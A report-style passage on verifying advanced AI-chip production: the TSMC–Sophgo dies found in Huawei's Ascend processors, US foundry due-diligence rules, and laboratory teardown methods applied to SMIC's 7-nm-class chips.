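In 2023 and 2024 TSMC made dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain. Sophgo ordered them as if they were its own products and then diverted them to Huawei, according to a 2026 letter from John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China. TrendForce's *Huawei's Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) notes that Sophgo has denied any connection with Huawei.

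TechInsights, a Canadian commercial chip-analysis firm, exposed the arrangement when it took apart at least one of Huawei's best AI accelerators and found an Ascend 910B processor made by TSMC. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported the finding on 22 October, citing people familiar with a report that was not public. TechInsights had told TSMC before publishing, and TSMC notified the US government, according to The Straits Times' *US alerted by TSMC of possible use of its chip by Huawei* (2024). TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, whose orders reportedly matched the die in Huawei's processor, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*.

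TSMC had the complete layout throughout. Its engineers could have seen many copies of one large arithmetic block and, at the edges of the die, interfaces for high-bandwidth memory. They could also have compared the design with Huawei's original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made. The catalogue entry for that chip in TechInsights' *Featured Report Analysis* mentions the same two features, memory interfaces and matrix blocks. Tom's Hardware, which examined photographs of the two generations, found many similarities and significant differences. It describes 32 AI cores in four clusters on the 910 and fewer cores on the 910B. A search for identical shapes might have found nothing, but an engineer comparing the two layouts would have had good reason to ask questions.

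The die's performance should have prompted TSMC to ask questions, whoever the customer was. McGuire's figure for the later Ascend 910C, which contains two of these dies, implies a TPP of roughly 6,300 per die. That was well above the October 2023 rules' limit of 4,800, so TSMC would have needed a licence even if Sophgo had been the real customer. An analyst told the Reuters news agency that the risk of the technology reaching a company like Huawei was too high for TSMC to escape responsibility, according to *Reuters*, a Dutch report by Tweakers.

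In TSMC's defence, Sophgo designed AI processors of its own, so the order was not unusual for the company. Moolenaar also writes that, before 2025, front companies could lie to a chipmaker about a chip's specifications and its end user. The official guidance was for foundries to be suspicious of chips with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits.

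Estimates of the quantity have grown. In October 2024 Patel and colleagues wrote of "thousands" of wafers, a small number compared with the tens of thousands that SMIC had run for the same processor. Moolenaar's letter cites a later SemiAnalysis estimate of about $500 million of wafers and refers to millions of dies. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

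The two later figures are compatible. If a wafer cost about $10,000, a plausible price for a 7-nm process, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, and each would have to yield 40 dies to make 2 million. A wafer has room for about 75 dies of 700 mm², so 40 would be a yield of just over half. A few thousand wafers could not have produced 2 million dies that large. No official count is public, and the estimates may share sources, so even the higher figures are uncertain.

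In October 2025, TechInsights again found TSMC dies, this time in several samples of the 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Notebookcheck reported TSMC's reply that this was the die identified a year earlier and that it had since halted production and sales. Huawei was evidently working through a stockpile. Notebookcheck also gives an estimate that Huawei would make 653,000 of these two-die processors, which would take about 1.3 million dies.

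The United States put Sophgo on its trade blacklist in early 2025, and that April Reuters reported that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Notebookcheck writes that TSMC has been fined, but Moolenaar still described the penalty as potential in his letter of August 2026. He added that TSMC has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns.

### The foundry due-diligence rule

BIS issued its new rule in January 2025, three months after the discovery. Under the old guidance, a foundry looked for warning signs that a chip might be restricted. Now it must presume that any logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below is a restricted AI chip and needs a licence for export anywhere in the world, unless the transaction qualifies for one of several exceptions.

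BIS provided three main ways to rebut the presumption. It keeps lists of approved chip designers and approved packaging companies, and it sets criteria for unlisted designers to count as "authorised". An approved designer can attest that its chip falls below the performance limits. An approved packager, or a foundry that does its own packaging, can instead confirm that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Foundries must also submit quarterly reports and vetting forms on authorised designers.

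A customer could evade the old transistor limit by ordering a die just under it and having another company combine that die with others into a product well over the performance limit. The packaging provisions address this because a transistor count made on the packaged product includes all the dies.

Transistor count is still a poor guide to performance. The A100 has a TPP of about 92 per billion transistors, so a chip of similar design would need 52 billion transistors to reach 4,800, close to the old warning level of 50 billion. The H100 has a TPP of about 198 per billion, so an equally efficient design would need only 24 billion and could exceed 4,800 while staying under the newer threshold of 30 billion. This would be a serious weakness in a treaty that restricted chip design, because an inspector who recorded only nodes and transistor counts would have missed that the H100 more than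 doubled the A100's performance per transistor.

The rule's legal standing became doubtful within months. Its worldwide licence requirement came from another regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that regulation. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued in a July letter that this decision had removed the requirement that made the foundry rule effective. Moolenaar, a Republican, called the situation ambiguous. He wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, foundries including TSMC had kept following the rule, but he feared that some might stop.

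BIS settled the matter in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, keeps the presumption for foundries and packagers, and reduces the ways to overcome it. Designers based in certain countries, or with a parent company there, can no longer overcome it unless they are approved or authorised, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). China is one of those countries, so a low transistor count is no longer enough to clear a chip from a Chinese designer that is neither approved nor authorised.

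The change also affects companies that nobody suspects of helping Huawei. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless they already have approved status. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC paused several shipments, some for designers outside China, while it reviewed their compliance. TSMC has not confirmed this. A source told Nikkei that the rule affected processors for smartphones and self-driving cars. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

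The stricter rule still relies on companies to describe their chips and customers truthfully. Vetting makes a false description riskier and harder to sustain, but it cannot show where a die goes after an approved company takes delivery. In the Sophgo case, the evidence came from a laboratory's teardown of a Huawei product, after TSMC had shipped most or all of the dies.

A verification body could look for such evidence routinely by requiring foundries to keep every layout and comparing those layouts with dies from accelerators in use. A match would identify the customer that ordered the die, as it reportedly did with Sophgo. If a die matched none, either a foundry had withheld a design or the die had come from a factory outside the inspection system.

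## How a finished chip is taken apart and measured

Laboratories start with steps that leave the chip intact and finish with steps that destroy it. An analyst who wants only the die's area and the number of its processor blocks can stop partway. The laboratory has to cut the die to identify the manufacturing process, and it usually has to strip several samples layer by layer to recover the whole circuit. In the table, a micrometre (µm) is a thousandth of a millimetre, or 1,000 nanometres.

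| Step | What the analyst learns | Detail needed | Does the sample survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the markings | Part numbers, makers, sometimes the packaging date | Legible lettering | Yes |
| Scan the package with X-rays | Number and size of dies, memory layers, solder connections | 1 to 10 µm | Yes |
| Remove the package | Nothing directly, but it exposes the die | None | The die does, but rarely as a working product |
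| Photograph the die | Die area, types of block, number of repeated blocks | About 1 µm | The die does, apart from any wiring removed for the photograph |
| Strip the layers under a scanning electron microscope | Shapes of cells and wires, and eventually the circuit | A few nanometres | No |
| Cut slices for a transmission electron microscope | Dimensions of transistors and the finest wires | Under a nanometre | No |

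### Opening the package

The lettering on a part sometimes identifies it outright. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart the processor and memory of a Huawei phone for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They learned the capacity, speed grade and process generation of the phone's Samsung memory from its part number. They also dated another maker's memory package to week 45 of 2025. Markings are easy to remove or fake, so a verification body would have to check them against the silicon.

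The next step is X-ray computed tomography (CT), in which software combines X-ray images of the package from many angles into a three-dimensional picture. Ahmad and Wagner used CT to estimate the size of some stacked memory dies without opening the package. The size was consistent with the known storage density of one manufacturer's process, which supported the identification of the dies. The layers of an HBM stack are tens of micrometres thick, so a scan can also show the number of layers, which is needed to work out memory capacity.

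CT scans of a package can't show the processor's circuits. Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology*, scanned Nvidia's Tesla P100, an older accelerator with the same CoWoS arrangement of processor and memory as the H100. At a resolution of 0.7 µm, they could see the solder bumps and the vertical connections through the interposer, but not the interposer's fine wiring. They advise that a feature should be two to three times as large as the scanner's resolution, or about 1.4 to 2.1 µm here, whereas the finest wires on an advanced die repeat every few hundredths of a micrometre.

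Faster scans capture less detail. Yahyaei and colleagues simulated inspection on a production line and calculated a resolution of around 7 µm. The resolution is limited partly because a large package needs room to rotate, so it can't sit close to the X-ray source. By their rule of thumb, inspectors scanning every package at a factory exit could probably still count memory layers but would miss most of the finer connections.

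Technicians then remove the package. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, describes the usual methods. Acid dissolves plastic packages, and a milling machine can cut away a metal lid that covers several dies. The sample may never work again, so laboratories have to run any performance tests before removing the package.

Once the die is exposed, an analyst can photograph it through an optical microscope, often after removing some of the thick upper wiring that hides the blocks. The analyst then annotates the photograph by marking the boundaries of each block and working out what it does, mainly from repeated patterns and comparison with chips whose layout is known. Memory is the easiest to recognise because it forms regular grids. Ahmad and Wagner worked out that each small array in one of the phone processor's caches held 128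 kibibytes, then multiplied by the number of arrays to get the size of the cache.

A photograph does not show how a block works. Ahmad and Wagner saw that the phone chip's smallest processor cores had shrunk since the previous model, but could not tell from the photographs whether Huawei had redesigned them.

### Stripping and slicing the die

Before stripping a die, a laboratory often cuts straight through all the layers of another one. The cut exposes each layer's thickness and material, and Karadağ and colleagues explain that technicians use this information to choose how to remove the layers. The options include liquid chemicals, polishing, and beams of ions that knock atoms off the surface. Technicians have to keep the surface flat and stop at the right depth, because removing too little leaves residue that obscures the layer they want to photograph, and removing too much destroys part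 of that layer.

A scanning electron microscope (SEM) sweeps a beam of electrons across each exposed layer and records the electrons that come back. It can resolve features of a few nanometres, but only at the surface, so the laboratory has to remove each layer to image the one beneath. Operators change detectors between layers because one type shows metal against insulation more clearly and another shows the relief of the transistor gates.

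Each image covers a tiny part of the die. *CRESS* (2026), a study of the risks from hardware reverse engineering, reports that an analyst may have to join up to 1,000 images. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum used 4,225 for a picture of one chip made with 65-nanometre technology. Software lines up the overlapping edges of neighbouring images, then aligns each layer with the one beneath it so that an analyst can follow a connection downwards.

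A transmission electron microscope (TEM) shows finer detail because its electrons pass through the sample, which must therefore be an extremely thin slice. Ahmad and Wagner cut slices in two perpendicular directions, one to show the transistors' fins and the even-numbered wiring layers, and the other to show the gates and the odd-numbered layers. Their most magnified images were 321 nanometres across, and a die the size of the H100's is tens of thousands of times as wide.

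Choosing where to cut is therefore a large part of the work. In eeNews Europe's *X-ray upgrade can see transistors in 3D*, the Intel engineer Baohua Niu explains that analysts first narrow the search with optical and other methods, then use an SEM, and then take a slice for a TEM. But a cut can still miss its target. Ahmad and Wagner aimed one at the phone chip's graphics circuits and found what looked like an unusual type of logic cell. Using a technique that identifies chemical elements from the X-rays a sample gives off, they determined that they had cut into a neighboring block of memory.

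The tools for preparing and imaging samples cost millions of dollars, according to Karadağ and colleagues, and SemiAnalysis spent about a year and a half building its laboratory before publishing its first report. A verification body could hire a commercial laboratory instead of building its own, but few can do this work on the most advanced chips.

### Measuring the manufacturing process

Since about 2012, most advanced chips have used transistors with fins, thin upright ridges of silicon that carry the current. A gate crosses over the fins and switches the current on and off. Four measurements give analysts most of what they need to compare the manufacturing processes for these chips. The values below are for the chip Ahmad and Wagner used as a reference, MediaTek's Helio G99, a cheap phone processor that TSMC made on its N6 process.

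| Measurement | What it describes | Helio G99 |
|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | Distance from one fin to the next within a transistor | 34 nm |
| Contacted gate pitch | Distance from one gate to the next, with room for an electrical contact between them | 57 nm |
| Cell height | Height of a row of standard cells | 240 nm |
| Lowest metal pitch | Distance from one wire to the next on the layer closest to the transistors | About 40 nm |

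These measurements have errors of several per cent. N6 is a refinement of TSMC's N7 process and has the same basic spacings, including a fin pitch usually given as 33 nm. On another wiring layer of the Helio G99, Ahmad and Wagner measured a pitch of about 43 nm where they expected 40, probably because the wires there were sparse. They warn that their figures for the smallest dimensions are approximate and come from only a handful of cuts. Errors of this size matter because most of the key dimensions shrank by only 5 to 19 per cent between SMIC's last two processes. An analyst can be more confident when several dimensions have changed together than when only one has.

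Analysts can also work out some of the manufacturing steps from the spacing. When features are too close together to print in one exposure, a factory can print a coarser pattern and then use its edges to create two or four times as many lines. For example, a printed pattern that repeats every 128 nm can produce fins every 32 nm. The method leaves small, regular differences in the width or spacing of the lines that a TEM can detect.

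This evidence does not always show what kind of machine made the chip. Ahmad and Wagner were willing to say whether a layer had gone through double or quadruple patterning, but not whether the factory had used extreme ultraviolet light, the most advanced form of lithography. TechInsights offers a more detailed reconstruction in its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, which it says includes measurements of every wiring layer and its vertical connections, a complete set of lithography masks, and the patterning technology used for each layer. An inspector would want that level of detail under the draft treaty's clause on fabrication, because a factory can improve its process by adding steps without buying a new kind of machine.

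Metal pitch is the measurement most likely to mislead when quoted alone. SMIC's newest process has a tighter lowest metal pitch than the chips Intel ships on its 18A process, although 18A fits far more transistors into the same area. Intel moves the power wiring to the back of the die, so the wires on the front don't need to be as close together. The upper wiring layers are even less useful because they depend on the product. Even two phone processors made on the same process can have different numbers of upper layers with different spacings.

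### Calculating transistor density

The usual way to turn the measurements into a density is a formula associated with Mark Bohr, a former Intel engineer. It uses two standard cells. A two-input NAND gate is one of the simplest logic circuits, and a scan flip-flop stores one bit and includes extra circuitry for testing the chip. The formula weights the first at 60 per cent and the second at 40 per cent, to represent a typical mixture of logic and storage:

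Density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a scan flip-flop ÷ its area)

A NAND gate has four transistors. On a process like N6, a reasonable assumption is that it is three gate pitches wide and that a scan flip-flop has 32 transistors and is 19 gate pitches wide. For the Helio G99:

NAND gate: 4 ÷ (3 × 57 nm × 240 nm) = 97.5 million transistors per mm²

Scan flip-flop: 32 ÷ (19 × 57 nm × 240 nm) = 123.1 million transistors per mm²

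0.6 × 97.5 + 0.4 × 123.1 = 107.7 million transistors per mm²

This is the figure Ahmad and Wagner publish for N6. Once the cell widths are fixed, the density depends only on gate pitch and cell height, and an error of 2 per cent in either changes it by about 2 per cent. A mistake about the cell widths causes a larger error. Neighbouring cells need a gap between them for electrical isolation, and older processes used a gap one gate pitch wider. An analyst who wrongly assumed the wider gap would calculate 90.6 million, which is 16 per cent too low.

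The result is the highest density the process can reach, not the average across a chip. Ahmad and Wagner estimate about 138 million transistors per mm² for a hypothetical future SMIC process and describe this as on a par with TSMC's N5. The H100, made on a process derived from N5, has 80 billion transistors on 814 mm², or 98 million per mm². Much of the difference comes from parts of real chips that the formula omits, including larger cells with more fins for fast-switching circuits, empty space, memory interfaces, and the control circuits around memory arrays. The wiring can also limit how closely a designer packs the cells. Ahmad and Wagner acknowledge that the formula works poorly for some newer TSMC processes, which alternate rows of cells with different numbers of fins.

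Stacking can also make transistor density misleading. If a maker puts one die on top of another and divides the total number of transistors by the area of the package they occupy, the density rises even though neither die has improved. According to Ahmad and Wagner, this method gives a theoretical 460 million transistors per mm² for AMD's MI450X accelerator. An agreement that used density as evidence of better fabrication would have to require a separate figure for each die.

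Density is also only loosely related to performance. The phone chip that Ahmad and Wagner took apart had roughly the density of N6, but they found from performance tests that it used far more power than Apple's chips for the same work.

### Recovering the circuit

An analyst who has neither the design files nor a working sample has to reconstruct the netlist to learn how many operations a matrix unit completes per cycle.

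Once the images are joined and aligned, software labels each part as wire, vertical connection, gate or insulation. It can recognise standard cells by comparing them with a library of reference pictures. If no library exists for the manufacturing process, the analyst first has to build one from recurring patterns in the images. Software then follows the wires from cell to cell and writes out the connections. This produces a very large unlabelled network, and a separate analysis then has to find the multipliers, adders and storage registers in it.

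Published research on chip teardowns lags well behind manufacturing. In their review, Karadağ and colleagues found that most papers that give a process node covered chips made at nodes from 180 to 28 nanometres, which the industry introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four papers covered transistors with fins, the kind used in every recent Nvidia AI chip, and none covered the newest type, in which the gate surrounds the channel on all sides. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so intelligence agencies and commercial laboratories may be considerably further ahead.

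Software now does most of the labelling. A program trained on images of one chip often does badly on another, because materials, shapes and brightness differ between processes and even between laboratories. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that full automation will remain unrealistic and that people will have to correct the output by hand. They also criticise how researchers measure errors, because a program can label nearly every pixel correctly and still join two wires that should be separate, which changes the circuit. Independent checking is also rare. Only 30 of the 187 papers released tools, images or other materials, and the reviewers could reproduce the main results of only seven.

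Error rates are easier to establish when analysts already have the layout. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* describes a 2023 experiment on chips made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. One researcher altered 40 details in the design files, and the others found 37 of the differences by comparing the files with SEM images of the cells. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. The software raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or about one in 3,000. On a chip with a billion cells, that rate would produce some 330,000 false alarms for people to check.

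A verification body would have a much simpler task if it compared an accelerator's die with the layouts that foundries had submitted. Two AI processor designs would differ in the size and arrangement of thousands of blocks, so inspectors could tolerate many small errors and might need to image only part of the die.

Full extraction of a large AI chip would take a long time. A microscope that records 10 million pixels per second, with each pixel covering 5 × 5 nanometres, would need about 38 days of continuous scanning to image one layer of an 814 mm² die, the size of the H100's. An advanced chip has more than ten layers, although the upper ones need less detail. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sought a faster system through its programme on Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics. The system was meant to image and reconstruct every layer of one square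 centimetre of a 10-nanometre chip in less than 25 days. Even at that speed, a die as large as the H100's would take about 200 days.

An analyst can find a chip's peak rate from only part of its circuit. The H100's die has 576 matrix units, so each one occupies at most 1.4 mm², even with an equal share of everything else on the die. The same microscope could scan one layer of that area in about an hour and a half. Karadağ and colleagues note that a perfect result requires several samples of a chip, because mistakes in preparation are irreversible. But a large AI chip contains hundreds of copies of the matrix unit, so if dust covers part of one, the analyst can look at the same part of another.

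### Imaging with X-rays and infrared light

X-rays can reveal a chip's inner layers without stripping them, and the best X-ray images now show individual transistors. These images are made by ptychography, in which researchers move the sample in tiny steps through an X-ray beam and record how the beam scatters at each position. The illuminated spots overlap, so a computer can reconstruct an image much sharper than any X-ray lens could produce. Repeating the process with the sample at different angles gives a three-dimensional picture.

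*High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz, 2024) reports a resolution of 4 nanometres on a commercial chip of the 7-nanometre class. Earlier images were blurred because the beam wobbled slightly during each exposure. The team took many short exposures at each position and used software to group those in which the beam was in the same place.

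The X-ray imaging left the sample intact, but cutting out the sample had already destroyed the chip. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports that researchers used a beam of ions to cut out a sample less than 5 µm across. The X-rays came from a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator as large as a building. Data collection took 40 hours, but an upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory cut this to one hour, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024).

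At its published speed, the method is far too slow to image a whole die. Aidukas and colleagues collected 14,000 resolution elements per second, or about 2 billion in 40 hours. If each is a cube 4 nanometres wide, the total volume is about 130 cubic micrometres. At that pace, imaging the bottom 5 µm of circuitry across an H100-sized die would take more than 140,000 years, or about 3,600 years at 40 times the speed. This hardly matters for process measurements, which need only a few small regions. A three-dimensional image also avoids the risk of cutting a slice in slightly the wrong direction.

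In a related technique, laminography, researchers tilt a flat sample in the beam, so they don't have to cut out a tiny pillar. They can scan a larger area coarsely, then zoom in where they choose. The Paul Scherrer Institute reports a resolution of 18.9 nanometres on a chip made with 16-nanometre technology. The chip still had to be polished to 20 µm thick, and the coarse scan took 30 hours and the detailed one another 60, according to the technology news site HEXUS. Thinning remains common. In *BeST* (2026), for example, researchers ground down the back of a 40-nanometre microcontroller before scanning it at a synchrotron in Hamburg.

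Synchrotrons are scarce, so other researchers are trying to do similar work with laboratory equipment. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues modified an electron microscope at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to produce X-rays (*Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray*, 2026). They resolved details of 75 to 80 nanometres on a chip made at the 130-nanometre node. The scan took just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 with their previous detector, and they estimate that two hours would have been enough. But it covered only about 1,200 cubic micrometres, and they had thinned the circuitry to 3.3 micrometres. Commercial X-ray scanners that need less preparation typically resolve 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, which is too coarse for the wiring of any modern processor.

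Infrared imaging is much less precise, but it could be more practical for routine inspections. Silicon blocks visible light but lets through infrared light with a wavelength above roughly 1.1 µm. Makers usually mount AI processors with their circuits facing down, so an inspector who removed the cooling equipment could see the circuits through the back of the die. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) cites work by the hardware designer Andrew Huang, who calls his version of the method infra-red, in-situ inspection. Ordinary lenses give a resolution of about a micrometre, and special lenses placed against the silicon can improve it several times over.

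At that resolution an inspector could see the large repeated blocks of an AI chip, which are often a millimetre or more across, but not individual transistors. The inspector could count the blocks, measure the die and compare the pattern with a declared layout, then put the chip back into service. Thick or heavily doped silicon absorbs some of the light, so some samples might need thinning. The method will also become harder to use as makers put power wiring on the back of the die, where the metal blocks the view. Intel already does this with 18A.

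### What images leave out

Even a perfect image of every transistor would not show a chip's maximum clock speed, which manufacturers set in its fuses or in firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware). An accelerator's firmware is usually in a separate memory chip on the circuit board. An analyst has to read it electronically, and it may be encrypted. The maker can also change it with an update after the sale.

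Fuses are tiny elements that the maker alters permanently with an electric current, often to turn off defective blocks or lower a product's performance. Some types change visibly, so an analyst can read them under an electron microscope, while others show almost no difference. The analyst also needs to know which fuse controls which block.

Images that show only the shapes of a chip's structures can also miss changes in dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* cites research on malicious circuits made by altering only the dopants. Such changes matter more for sabotage than for estimating performance, since a maker could hardly hide thousands of extra arithmetic units this way.

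A laboratory cannot determine yield, the share of dies that work, from a finished chip either. The manufacturer tests every die and discards the failures before selling the rest, so a laboratory that buys a hundred working chips cannot tell whether the factory discarded ten others or a thousand. The die's area shows how many dies would fit on a wafer, but the yield is in the factory's test records.

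## What teardowns of Chinese chips have established since 2022

Since 2022, commercial laboratories have repeatedly taken apart chips made by SMIC, China's leading foundry. They worked in conditions much like those a verification body would face, since the United States was using export controls to hold SMIC back and SMIC said little about what it could make. Analysts have found all three successive versions of SMIC's 7-nm-class process, called N+1, N+2 and N+3, in products on sale.

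### A Bitcoin-mining chip

The first discovery was a Bitcoin-mining chip that TechInsights bought on the open market. *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* reported that SMIC "appears to have used 7nm technology" to make it. TechInsights then compared the chip with TSMC's 7-nm process and found many similarities. It stated without qualification that SMIC had reached 7 nm in *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*.

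SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* made the news public on 20 July 2022. MinerVa, which sold the miners, said the chip had been in production since July 2021, and it had put product details on its website that September, so the discovery came 10 to 12 months late. The July 2021 date relies on MinerVa's word, because nothing TechInsights reported about the chip shows when production began.

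The chip was also weak evidence of a complete 7-nm process. It measured only 4.6 × 4.2 mm, and mining chips need little memory. TechInsights considers a process true 7-nm only if it has both smaller logic circuits and smaller memory cells, and it said this chip probably demonstrated only the logic, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech*.

Analysts also disagreed about which version of SMIC's process the chip used. SemiAnalysis first called it N+2, and Tom's Hardware could not tell. The title of a later TechInsights report, *MinerVa Semiconductor MINERVA7 Bitcoin ASIC SMIC N+1 7 nm FinFET*, labels it N+1, and SemiAnalysis now uses that label too. An inspector who relied on the first label would have overestimated SMIC's progress by a generation.

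TechInsights said its early images suggested that SMIC's process was "a close copy" of TSMC's. TSMC had sued SMIC for copying in 2002 and 2006, and SMIC had hired TSMC engineers. But similar dimensions do not show how SMIC arrived at them, since two factories using much the same equipment might independently make many of the same choices.

### Huawei's phone and laptop chips

Huawei launched its Mate 60 Pro phone on 29 August 2023. The published specifications gave no information about the processor's power, according to Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023). TechInsights gave Reuters its results on 4 September and said it had analysed the phone within 24 hours.

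TechInsights identified the process used to make the Kirin 9000S processor by elimination. The die measured 107 mm², only 2 per cent larger than an earlier Kirin that TSMC had made on a 5-nm process, so area alone could not identify the process. Features on the die suggested that SMIC had made it. The first measurements showed dimensions smaller than those of SMIC's 14-nm process but larger than those of a 5-nm process. TechInsights then measured the gates, fins and lowest wires and concluded that the chip was 7-nm class, made on SMIC's N+2 process.

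TechInsights followed with a fuller study, *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis*, which lists the hundreds of steps needed to make the chip. It also describes N+2 as supporting embedded memory cells, which the mining chip probably lacked. Yole Group, a second research firm, made the same identification in *Huawei Mate 60 Pro*.

TechInsights identified the N+2 process within a week of the phone's launch, but by then SMIC had been working on it for more than three years, since at least early 2020, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. The teardown therefore gave no early warning of the research. SMIC had mentioned N+2 in public beforehand, but a company breaking a treaty would presumably keep such work secret.

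Commentators also disagreed about the yield of the Kirin 9000S, which some put at 10 per cent. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, called that figure nonsense and reported that Chinese sources claimed about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. That defect density implies a yield of about 86 per cent for a die of this size under a standard formula, whereas a 10 per cent yield would require about 15 times as many defects. They also cited the clean, regular structures in TechInsights' images and the small differences in performance between phones as evidence against the low figure. They admitted that none of this was conclusive, and examining the chip could not establish its yield.

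The silicon also did not show which design software Huawei had used. Industry officials told CSIS that Huawei most likely used pirated American software. Ahmad and Wagner instead treat the series of Kirin processors since 2023 as proof that Huawei had working Chinese design tools.

TechInsights twice found that rumours had overstated SMIC's progress. It found a 7-nm processor in Huawei's Mate 70 phones, where reports had predicted a 6-nm one, according to PhoneArena's *Mystery solved as report tells us which chip powers Huawei's Mate 70*. In May 2025 Huawei launched a folding laptop with the Kirin X90 processor, which many people expected to be SMIC's first 5-nm chip. About a month later, TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) identified it as another chip made with N+2, SMIC's 7-nm process.

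TechInsights then suggested that SMIC probably could not yet run a 5-nm-equivalent process at scale. That was a reasonable guess, but examining one laptop could not reveal what SMIC was preparing for other products. A phone with an N+3 processor went on sale within six months, so SMIC was almost certainly far along with N+3 when TechInsights examined the laptop. TechInsights had also been calling N+3 a 5-nm process, but its own measurements of the phone chip contradicted that label.

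### The Kirin 9030 compared with a TSMC chip

That phone was the Mate 80 Pro Max, which Huawei launched in late November 2025. On 11 December, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified its Kirin 9030 processor as an N+3 chip. TechInsights described the process as a more compact version of SMIC's 7-nm technology, but still "significantly less scaled" than the commercial 5-nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. TechInsights made the measurements available only to subscribers.

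Six months later, Ahmad and Wagner published detailed figures for the Kirin 9030 and, for comparison, the Helio G99, a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes on N6. They give most of the changes since N+2 as percentages, and the N+2 figures below are calculated from these. The N+2 density is also based on the assumption that standard cells in N+2 and N+3 are the same number of gate pitches wide.

| Measurement | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 (Kirin 9030) | TSMC N6 (Helio G99) |
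|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | Not given | 30–32 nm | 34 nm |
| Contacted gate pitch | About 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Lowest metal pitch | About 40 nm | 32.5 nm | About 40 nm |
| Next metal pitch up | About 42 nm | 38 nm | About 57 nm |
| Transistor density, millions per mm² | About 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

N+3 and N6 have the same gate pitch, so SMIC's 5 per cent density advantage comes entirely from its cell being 12 nm shorter. SMIC saved height by placing the electrical contact for each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, while TSMC puts it off to one side on N6. If the two cell heights were each wrong by 2 per cent in opposite directions, the advantage could shrink to about 1 per cent. N+3 is therefore about as dense as N6, but whether it is denser is less certain.

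The improvement over N+2 is much better supported. The shorter cell and tighter gate pitch together make a standard cell about 18 per cent smaller. Photographs of the dies separately show that one type of memory array also shrank by 18 per cent and the middle-sized processor cores by about 22 per cent. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the rest of the cores' reduction to a better layout. They caution that N+2's memory cells were unusually large, so SMIC was partly catching up.

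The lowest metal pitch is about 19 per cent smaller on N+3 than on N6, but this added little to density because SMIC used the finer wires to fit five between the power lines of each cell, where N+2 and N6 have four. The extra wire makes it easier to connect the transistors inside the cell but takes up room. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that going back to four wires could make a future SMIC cell about 15 per cent shorter.

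### Working out how SMIC made the fins

Ahmad and Wagner also used the spacing of the fins to infer how SMIC might have made them. In the processor cores, the fins came in pairs about 32 nm apart, and the gaps between pairs alternated between 78 and 88 nm. One possible explanation was that SMIC had printed lines alternately 110 and 120 nm apart and formed a fin along both edges of each line. This would match the measurements (32 + 78 = 110 and 32 + 88 = 120), but it would be a complicated and unusual way to make fins.

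A second clue was the more complex pattern of fins, in rows of three and five, in a block of memory beside the graphics circuits. One set of printed lines should account for the fins in both places. The analysts concluded that SMIC had printed lines every 128 nm across the whole die and doubled their density twice, first to one every 64 nm and then to one every 32 nm. SMIC could then remove unneeded fins, which would leave the wider gaps.

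Removing fins from a perfect 32-nm grid would leave gaps of 64 or 96 nm, but the actual gaps differ from these by at least 8 nm. The reconstruction is plausible but less certain than the measured spacings it is based on. TechInsights has made its own reconstruction of the process, including the masks, so a subscriber to both reports could compare them.

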